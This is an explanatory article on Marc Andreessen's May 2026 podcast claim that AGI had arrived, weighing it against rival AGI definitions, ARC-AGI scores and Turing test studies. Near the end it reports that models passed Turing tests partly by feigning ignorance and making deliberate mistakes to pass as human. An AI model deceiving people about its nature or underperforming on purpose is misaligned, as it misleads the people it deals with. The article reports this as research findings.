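# Marc Andreessen's claim on Joe Rogan's podcast that AGI has been reached

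## What Andreessen said to Joe Rogan, and when

In May 2026 the American investor Marc Andreessen said on *The Joe Rogan Experience* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed and had for about three months. By AGI he meant AI that is "as smart as a person". The term usually means AI that matches people across the range of mental abilities, unlike AI that is good at one thing, such as chess or translation. Researchers' definitions vary considerably, and they have never agreed on a test for it.

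As a programmer at the University of Illinois, Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, which Fortune (2023) describes as the first widely used web browser. He then co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Stratechery, *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*). The firm, usually called a16z, holds stakes in many AI companies. Joe Rogan is a comedian who hosts long, loosely structured conversations with one guest at a time. Andreessen had already appeared on his show for 160 minutes in July 2023, according to upcarta's *#2010* (2023), an entry in an online directory.

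Andreessen was talking about large language models. Companies train these neural networks on very large amounts of text to continue it, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on large language models. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, in a loop until it has finished a task, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers one question and waits for the next.

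A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on OSWorld-V, a benchmark that simulates office work on a desktop computer, against a human baseline of 72.4%, according to Analytics Drift's *Marc Andreessen Says AGI Is Already Here*. That score covers one kind of work, so it does not by itself show that the model is "as smart as a person."

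### The date of the episode

The episode, number 2501, came out on Tuesday 19 May 2026, and a16z reposted it the next day as *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). Besides AI, the two discuss surveillance, China, wealth taxes, crime, housing and nuclear energy. The firm's summary describes AI as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" that gives individuals abilities for which they once needed a team of experts. The summary does not use the term AGI, although the press picked up Andreessen's claim about it.

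News coverage came slowly. ForkLog, which mostly covers cryptocurrency, published *Bots Manage Bots* on 27 May. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026) followed on 2 June, and TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* on 6 June. TechRadar mentioned only "a recent interview", without a date, and its report is the main reason people often place the claim in June.

Counted from the episode's release on 19 May, "about three months ago" means roughly the third week of February 2026. Counted from TechRadar's report 18 days later, it means early March. The episode is the right starting point because Andreessen tied his claim to specific model versions, all of which have release dates. Rogan may have recorded the conversation some days before he published it, which would push the date back a little further.

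### What he said, in order

The exchange about AGI runs from about 1:41 to 1:57 in the recording, some sixteen minutes of a three-hour episode. It begins when Rogan asks Andreessen to "sell" AI, meaning to make the case for it. Andreessen defines AGI as AI that is as smart as a person, then immediately says, "I actually think we crossed that about 3 months ago." TechRadar's headline omits "I actually think", which marks the statement as an opinion. ForkLog also noted that this was Andreessen's opinion, and that he appealed to neither an industry consensus nor a scientific definition.

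He then names the models: GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Claude 4.6 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.0 (Google) and Grok 4.3 (Elon Musk's xAI). His point is that these models, from four competing companies, all reached AGI at about the same time. TechRadar left Grok out of its list, and Blaze Media changed "Claude 4.6" to Claude Opus 4.6, the larger model of that generation and probably the one he meant.

He then gives his reason, saying that "99% of the time" the AI's answer is better than what he would get from "almost any expert I have access to". Machine-made transcripts of the episode don't label speakers, but TechRadar and ForkLog both attribute the 99% remark to Andreessen, along with the one about three months.

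Rogan responds that this ought to be massive news. Andreessen compares it to the passing of the Turing test, for decades the best-known milestone in AI, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He says that ChatGPT "blew right through" the test when it came out in late 2022, and that hardly anyone stopped to take it in. The conversation then turns to programmers, and Andreessen claims that AI now writes code better than the best of them.

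Elsewhere in the episode, Andreessen says he used chatbots while he was ill, and calls them "the best doctor in the history of the world". According to ForkLog, his reasons were that a chatbot is available around the clock and will guide a patient step by step. Those are real advantages over most doctors, but neither shows that a chatbot's advice is accurate. So the remark supports the 99% claim less than it seems to, unless "better" includes convenience as well as accuracy.

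He also says that progress is fastest where there are "provably correct answers", and lists mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and programming. This is sensible (though biology looks out of place on the list), but it fits a little awkwardly with the 99% figure. If progress is fastest where someone can check the answer, the lead over experts should be smaller in law, business or politics, where often nobody can, and those subjects must make up a fair share of the questions an investor asks.

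Andreessen describes programming mostly in terms of agents. He says the leading practice in Silicon Valley is for one person to run about 20 AI bots at once, day and night, and check on them about every ten minutes. Within a year, he expects it to be routine for each of 10 to 20 bots to have another 10 to 20 under it, for a total of 110 to 420 bots per person. He then expects further layers, with one developer in charge of as many as 1,000 bots. His claim about AGI does not depend on these forecasts, which still include a person at the top who checks the work.

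Andreessen treats robots as still to come. TechRadar reports that he expects AGI to power them and sees Musk's companies as well placed to build them. His phrase "as smart as a person" therefore covers only mental work, and the objection that no AI can yet clear a table or fix a sink would not address his claim.

### The post of April 2026

Andreessen had made much the same claim six weeks earlier. According to Analytics Drift, he posted "AGI is already here" on X on 6 April 2026. He framed it with a line usually credited to the novelist William Gibson, that the future has already arrived and is just not evenly distributed. Feng, in *AGI Is Here. Do You Have a Ticket?*, combines the two parts into one sentence and dates it to "a few days" before 8 April. Feng's wording is a loose translation, so the meaning of the second part is more certain than its exact words.

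Andreessen posted a joke on 8 April that gives some idea of what he meant by uneven distribution. The day before, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners and about 40 other organisations, along with $100 million in usage credits. Andreessen's joke listed the new "AGI pricing" as minus $9 million for eleven particular companies and infinity for everybody else. As Feng explains, the first figure is the $100 million divided by eleven.

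Analytics Drift complained that the Gibson line turns a question about what the models can do into one about who has access to them. That criticism of the April post seems fair, since the post gave no definition or evidence. It applies less to the Rogan episode, where Andreessen gave a definition and at least one reason.

The two versions also aren't fully consistent. Taken literally, the joke applies the word AGI to a model that almost nobody could use, whereas the public could use the four models he named to Rogan. His date of about three months before the episode also falls well before Anthropic announced Mythos. A joke is weak evidence, though, and the post of 6 April came out a day before the announcement, so he may not have had Mythos in mind when he wrote it. But the May version makes the stronger claim. If it is right, anyone with a subscription could already talk to an AGI, and the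 restricted model was something beyond that.

### The argument, step by step

Andreessen was making conversation, and he did not lay his reasoning out in order. Put into numbered premises, with the conclusion and its date at the end, it looks like this:

1. AGI is AI that is as smart as a person. (The definition.)
2. 99% of the time, current frontier models give him a better answer than almost any expert he can reach. (The expert claim.)
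3. The same models write code better than the best programmers. (The programmer claim.)
4. An AI that answers better than experts do is as smart as a person. (The unstated premise.)
5. So AGI exists. (The conclusion.)
6. It came into existence about three months before the episode, with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.0 and Grok 4.3. (The date.)

The Turing test is not on the list because the argument does not depend on it. Andreessen brings it up to answer Rogan, who is puzzled that people haven't noticed something this big. He says they also missed a famous milestone when ChatGPT passed the test in 2022. If ChatGPT did not pass, he would lose his explanation for the lack of headlines, but the case for AGI would not change.

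The argument depends mostly on an unstated premise that giving good answers is all there is to being smart. Someone could accept both the expert claim and the programmer claim and still deny that AGI exists, on the grounds that a person also decides which questions are worth asking, keeps a project on course for months and learns from what went wrong. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but few people concluded from this that the machines were as smart as the players.

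The comparison with chess is not quite fair to Andreessen, because a chess program wins at one game and he is talking about almost any expert on almost any subject. Breadth is a large part of what "general" means, so his claim about experts, if true, counts for much more than a win at chess. Analytics Drift dismissed the April post by arguing that models which beat people at coding or financial modelling are "narrow intelligence applied at scale". That objection holds for a few skills but weakens as the list grows, and Andreessen's list is supposed to cover nearly everything he asks about.

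Andreessen's claim about experts can be read in two very different ways. On the weaker reading, he puts all his questions to one expert and to the AI, and the AI does better on 99% of them. That wouldn't be very surprising, because any system with broad knowledge will beat a specialist on most questions outside the specialty. On the stronger reading, he takes each question to the right specialist, such as a medical question to a doctor, and the AI still does better on 99% of them. TechRadar's paraphrase, a system that behaves like a world-class doctor, lawyer and programmer, points to the stronger reading. So does the use he makes of the claim, since the weaker reading would show only that the models know about more subjects than any one person does.

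On either reading, his evidence is his own experience. He asks the questions and judges the answers knowing which ones came from a machine, and he probably rarely asks a machine and a human expert the same question. But a billionaire investor can reach better experts than most people can, so he may be comparing the machine's answers to an unusually high standard. Outsiders can check the claim about programmers more easily, by running the code to see whether it works.

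If one of the four models turned out to be too recent for "three months ago", Andreessen would have the timing wrong, but AGI might still exist. Companies released stronger models after May 2026, but even if one of those is as smart as a person, that does not make him right about the four he named.

All of this depends on whether "a person" in the definition means a typical adult or the best specialist in each field. Andreessen's words support both readings, because he defines AGI by comparison with a person but compares AI with experts when he argues that AGI has been reached.

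## What "as smart as a person" could mean

Testing whether an AI is "as smart as a person" requires deciding which person to compare it with, on which tasks, with what help, and how reliable it has to be. Andreessen didn't specify any of these. Researchers have proposed more exact definitions of AGI, but the definitions differ so much that the same model can come close to meeting one and fall far short of another.

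### What the definition leaves open

The obvious person to compare AI with is a typical one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes using a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Andreessen's comparison with experts is stricter only within each expert's subject. A cardiologist knows far more than most people about hearts, but is probably about average at following a film or learning a card game. So an AI could outperform every expert in the expert's own field and still do worse than most adults at everyday tasks like these.

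This matters because an AI's abilities don't all rise together. Models far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers call "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. This unevenness makes progress hard to judge. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

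Help matters because people rarely use a model on its own. The software around it, or harness, supplies instructions and tools and controls which earlier material the model can access. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the tools. They admit that a model's intelligence then depends partly on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They would also give the people in the comparison the same tools.

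Andreessen's figure for reliability, 99%, describes how often the AI beats an expert, not how often it is right. If it were also right 99% of the time, that would be excellent for single questions. But in a project with 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the AI would finish without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The real figure could be higher, because agents can catch and repair some of their errors. It could also be lower, because errors aren't spread evenly. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a good performance into a bad one, and users find it hard to predict when.

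### The rival definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is much stricter than anything Andreessen said to Rogan. An AI that only answers questions isn't highly autonomous, however good its answers are, and "economically valuable work" includes nursing and plumbing as well as law.

OpenAI now relies less on the 2018 charter. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept"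 at the launch. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this remark as a sign that the term had become marketing.

Google DeepMind has a scale where OpenAI has a single line. Morris (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, crosses performance (how well a system does) with generality (whether it does one narrow thing or a wide range of things). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute list the performance levels:

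- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A general system at any of these levels counts as AGI, so one at the Emerging level is called "Emerging AGI". The program AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is "Virtuoso Narrow AI". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) placed the language models of 2024 at Emerging and wrote that no general system had yet reached Competent. They also objected to treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels for it. Their objection bears on Andreessen's case because the models he was talking about could answer questions on nearly any subject, but answering questions is only one way of being useful.

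Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and helped coin the term AGI, sets a lower bar but allows no exceptions. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as AI that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". An AI that only met a lower bar would fail at things we expect of almost anyone, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one.

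Legg would test for AGI in two stages. First, the AI attempts a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which researchers know how people typically perform. Failing any of them rules it out. If it passes, a team gets a month or two to look inside the system and search for another mental task that people can typically do and the AI can't. If they find none, Legg would accept the AI as AGI for most practical purposes. "Full AGI" comes later, when AI can also match the most extraordinary human achievements, such as a new theory in physics or a great symphony.

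Legg thought in December 2025 that AI hadn't yet met this standard. Models were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as anyone in a new job has to. They also had trouble with visual reasoning, such as telling which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. Legg mentioned people outside the technology industry who think AI already has human intelligence, because it speaks more languages than they do and is better at mathematics. Andreessen works in the industry, but he makes much the same kind of argument.

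Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, means by AGI a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to Legg's full AGI. Burnell and colleagues have gone furthest in turning that idea into something measurable. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking)
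- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

The result is a percentile for each faculty instead of a single score. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. The researchers would still want further checks, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. They have not scored any real model this way, and in March 2026 they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

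François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, judges a system's intelligence by how it gets its skills. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A model that writes superb code after training on billions of lines of it has shown skill, but that alone is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. How it handles tasks its training did not prepare it for is better evidence.

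The most lenient recent definition is in *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), which uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It is lenient because "most" permits some serious gaps. Even so, the paper describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper rejects economic definitions, including one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which AGI is AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. It points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

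Hendrycks and colleagues base their method on the study of human intelligence. Over more than a century, psychologists gave people many mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find which abilities tend to go together. The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory, leaving out physical ones such as movement and touch. They give each of the ten a weight of 10% and count a total of 100% as AGI.

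| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the continent most at risk of turning to desert | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
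| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Find the largest of several numbers quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so an investor who mostly types questions into a chatbot would see it at its best. It loses 43 points elsewhere, including ten for long-term memory storage, seven for speed, and six each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision. Both models score zero on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which accounts for four of the six points GPT-5 loses on retrieval.

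No ability can contribute more than ten points, so a model that scores zero on memory storage can total at most 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even 90% could mislead, because such a model would have a form of amnesia and would have to relearn its context in every interaction. They recommend publishing all ten scores, not just the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores differently, so that a high score in one area can't offset a failure in another. Simply multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

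So the 57% depends on choices that other researchers could reasonably make differently, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the weights, the way of adding up scores, and the conditions under which a model may use memory. The last choice matters a good deal for newer systems, because a chatbot that saves notes about its user can recall an address the next day without having learned it the way a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and web search as workarounds that hide a weakness in memory, so they would probably be reluctant to give full marks for notes.

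None of the four models Andreessen named has a published score. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the scores from the original paper. The newer models would surely beat GPT-5's 57%, but by how much is unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues did write in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

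### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Andreessen has said that AI combines fluid and crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and people rely mostly on it when they work out the rules of a new game by playing it. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and practised skill, which a good crossword solver mostly relies on.

The table above gives him some support. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, so its intelligence was almost purely crystallized. GPT-5 scored 9 and 7. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for the part of reasoning they call adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's own guesses. Adaptation is worth only one point in 100 under their definition but is close to the whole of intelligence under Chollet's.

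The three versions of the ARC-AGI test are meant to measure fluid intelligence. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a puzzle with coloured grids, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. By spring 2026, AI was doing very well on both. GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in April, compared with about 60% for the average human tester, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). By August the best verified score was about 92%, according to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026).

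ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games and that frontier models scored below 1%. Models released in the following weeks also scored below 1%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, by ddxgz, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than the Claude 4.6 that Andreessen named. Scores depend partly on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so 0.43% may understate how far GPT-5.5 got. But it is still a very poor result for one of the four models that Andreessen said were as smart as a person.

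The human baseline of 100% isn't an average person's score. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two finished it, according to an ARC Prize passage that brianpeiris posted on a forum. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game in which nine of ten people finished every level, and another in which only two did and three got no further than the first level. Typical people would therefore score well below 100%, though far above 1%.

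The gap then closed in about four months. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and with the second harness Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

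The 99.9% run was less efficient than the human testers when measured by cost. It cost almost $19,000, which would be about $139 a game if it had covered all 135 games, and it covered fewer. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried. Chollet's definition does not specify whether efficiency means few actions or low cost, but ARC Prize uses actions in its comparison with humans.

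The score differs by 37 percentage points between the two harnesses, which again raises the question of how much help a model should get. According to The Decoder, Chollet has argued that a general intelligence should handle any new task without special assistance, since ordinary people can. ARC Prize accordingly expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, and 62.7% falls short of that. But people keep their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that wipes it arguably handicaps the model. It may be fairer to use the second harness when comparing a model with a person, and the standard one when comparing models with each other.

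ARC Prize does not claim that either score makes Astra AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules, unlike most of the world. An expert told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. A high score leaves open what else the model can do, but a score below 1% on games that most people can at least partly play is strong evidence that a model is not "as smart as a person" in Chollet's sense or Legg's.

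### The forgetful consultant

Andreessen assumes, without saying so, that an AI that answers questions better than experts is as smart as a person. To test only that assumption, suppose everything he said about AI's answers is true. Imagine a consultant who answers every question better than any expert but remembers nothing from one day to the next and cannot carry out a project. She could find the flaw in a bridge design in minutes, but she wouldn't remember seeing it the next day, and she could never manage the bridge's construction.

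Most people would call her brilliant. Some patients with severe amnesia score normally on intelligence tests, and nobody concludes that they are stupid. So the premise is reasonable if "smart" has its everyday meaning. But a firm couldn't employ her as it employs other people. Somebody would have to brief her every morning, break each project into questions and combine her answers, and that person would be doing a large part of the job.

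An AI like her would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, because it isn't highly autonomous. It would also fail Legg's test, because people can typically remember the previous day, and an opposing team would discover on the second day that the AI can't. It would lack Hassabis's full range of abilities too. Chollet's definition is slightly harder to apply. The AI might get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, since each game fits into a day, but it would hardly have acquired the skills if it lost them overnight.

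Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 90% at most, with nearly all the lost points due to memory. Its inability to carry out projects would barely lower its score, because planning is worth one point and their definition leaves out acting on one's own initiative. An AI with a perfect memory that couldn't run a project might score 99%. This seems a weakness in a definition of human-level AI, though a deliberate one, since they set out to measure mental abilities and not usefulness at work.

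The consultant fares best under definitions that require only "most" tasks. She is far above the median person on most cognitive tasks, so an AI like her would probably be AGI as *From AGI to ASI* uses the term. Such an AI might or might not qualify on the "Levels of AGI" scale. The scale rates autonomy separately, which helps her case, but it counts the ability to learn new skills as part of being general, which weakens it. So Andreessen's premise holds under a lenient definition but fails under those that require the whole range of human abilities.

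The models of May 2026 were less limited than the consultant, because they could keep notes and carry out some projects, but they also made mistakes that she never would. In an April essay, *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd judged that they still fell short at Pokémon, a children's video game that takes days to play through, and were weaker than human experts at novel research and at leading a company.

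### The definitions applied

The December column below relies mainly on GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Newer models are presumably at least as capable, but greater capability is not a substitute for a missing test. "Unknown" means no published result settles the matter.

| Definition | The four models he named (May 2026) | The strongest models of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, better than people at most economically valuable work | No; they still fell short on long tasks, and much paid work is physical | Unknown for mental work, which turns on whether AI can do whole jobs; no sign of it for physical work |
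| "Levels of AGI": performance crossed with generality | At least Emerging; Competent unknown | At least Emerging; Competent or higher is plausible but unknown |
| Legg's minimal AGI: whatever people can typically do | No; frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 | Unknown; no published result from the two-stage test |
| Hassabis: the full range of human cognitive abilities | No, since this is stricter than minimal AGI | Unknown; several faculties lacked good tests in March 2026 |
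| Chollet: learns any skill as efficiently as a person | No; GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 | Unknown; GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% across ten abilities | Score unknown, almost certainly below 100% | Score unknown; at most 90% without long-term memory storage |
| *From AGI to ASI*: the median person on most cognitive tasks | No, in the paper's own judgement, though this is the closest call | Unknown, but more likely than under the stricter definitions |

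## Whether ChatGPT passed the Turing test in 2022

Andreessen's explanation for the lack of headlines about AGI depends on ChatGPT having passed the Turing test in late 2022, although none of the definitions of AGI above requires a machine to pass it. The experiments don't support the 2022 date. In 2023 the family of models behind the first ChatGPT did no better than a simple program from the 1960s, and the first clear pass of the full test came in 2025.

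### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the version that later became standard, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

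Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. People often turn this forecast into a pass mark of 30%, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing did not intend it as his criterion. The low mark has led to at least one doubtful pass. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman reportedly passed at a Royal Society event by convincing 33% of the judges, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025). Andreessen (2014) posted that June about the online dispute over whether a bot had passed, so he has known for years that such claims are contested. Most researchers now prefer a mark of 50%, at which the interrogator does no better than chance.

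Turing didn't think failing the test would prove much, because a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's. A man pretending to be a machine would likewise give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. But Turing thought this objection wouldn't matter if a machine could play the game well. He also expected the machine to make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer 100 too low.

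### The experiments

Researchers began running the test within months of ChatGPT's release. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), by two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, was the first large study to include both GPT-3.5, the family behind the original ChatGPT, and an older program for comparison. The older program was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows a short list of rules. The 1,979 participants, recruited through social media, played 6,845 games on a public website. In each game, an interrogator chatted with one witness, either a person or a program, for up to five minutes and then judged whether the witness was human. The researchers tried 45 combinations of model, settings and prompt (the written instructions a model receives).

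Interrogators took ELIZA for a person in 22% of its games. GPT-3.5 passed for a person in 20% with its best prompt and in fewer with the others. The two-point gap is too small to show that ELIZA was better, and the order was reversed in people's first games. But GPT-3.5 fell far short of 50%, and even of the 30% that Turing forecast. GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months after ChatGPT, reached 49.7% with its best prompt and 6% with its worst. Real people convinced the interrogator that they were human only 66% of the time, partly because some of them pretended to be bots for fun.

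The next study is the best evidence for Andreessen's side. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) paid 500 people to play one game each, again with one witness and a five-minute limit. They ran about 100 games for each type of witness. GPT-4 convinced 54% of interrogators and GPT-3.5 convinced 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a model from ChatGPT's family did pass a simplified test.

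Jones and Bergen, though, tested a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 rather than the 2022 model, and used a prompt they had refined over hundreds of games. With an earlier form of that prompt, GPT-3.5 was judged human in only 14% of 28 games in 2023. The newer model, the revised prompt and the different participants could each account for some of the improvement. The original model might have done as well with the right instructions, but nobody showed that it could. The ChatGPT released in November 2022 would have failed as soon as anyone asked whether it was human, because it readily said that it was an AI.

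Both studies left out the human who competes against the machine in Turing's game. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) included one. The interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side on a split screen and had to say which was the person. This is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators had picked out the machine more than 90% of the time, which makes a pass in 2022 look even less likely.

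The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, they judged it to be the human 36% of the time.

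A later replication with 205 participants tripled the time limit to 15 minutes and used GPT-5, because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, just high enough to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

The table shows the share of games in which interrogators judged each witness to be human. In the three-party columns, a real person's rate depends on the opponent.

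| Witness | One witness, 2023 | One witness, 2024 | Three-party, 5 minutes | Three-party, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5–20% | 50% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 6–50% | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | – | – | 21% | – |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | – | – | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | – | – | 36% | – |
| Llama 3.1, persona | – | – | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | – | – | 73% | – |
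| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Real people | 66% | 67% | 27–79% | 41–83% |

Jones and Bergen first released the three-party results in 2025. *PNAS* published the final version on 19 May 2026, the day Rogan's episode came out. Jones and Bergen write in the paper that no system had passed in the previous 75 years. By the three-party standard, Andreessen's date is more than two years too early, or about a year and a half too early if the one-witness version counts.

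Nobody has yet run a comparable test with expert interrogators, or one lasting an hour or more, and Jones and Bergen list both as future work. It isn't clear that experts would do much better. In 2023, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the models, but knowledge of the models made no significant difference in the 2024 study or the 15-minute replication. Other researchers have changed the format. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had models write whole group discussions, and participants correctly identified the human ones 61% of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) puts several people and several AIs into the same test, on the grounds that the classic set-up covers only a narrow range of conversation.

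### What a pass shows

Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but most of the actual interrogators made small talk. In the five-minute three-party games, 61% of interrogations included questions about the witness's day or personal details, and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators mostly cited the witness's style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. A gap in the witness's knowledge was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it human.

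The models did well partly by appearing less capable than they were. The 2024 prompt told GPT-4 that it was bad at maths and not very knowledgeable. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that this isn't the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. Passing this way also fits badly with the rest of Andreessen's case, because an AI that gave better answers than experts 99% of the time would be recognised as an AI within minutes unless it gave worse answers than it could.

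Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, which is an odd sort of success. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never score above 50%, because the interrogator of a perfect imitation could only guess. An interrogator who reversed every verdict about GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so the model was not strictly indistinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen fairly reply that two real people would also differ in how human they seemed, but this means that the test measures how well a witness fits other people's idea of a human being.

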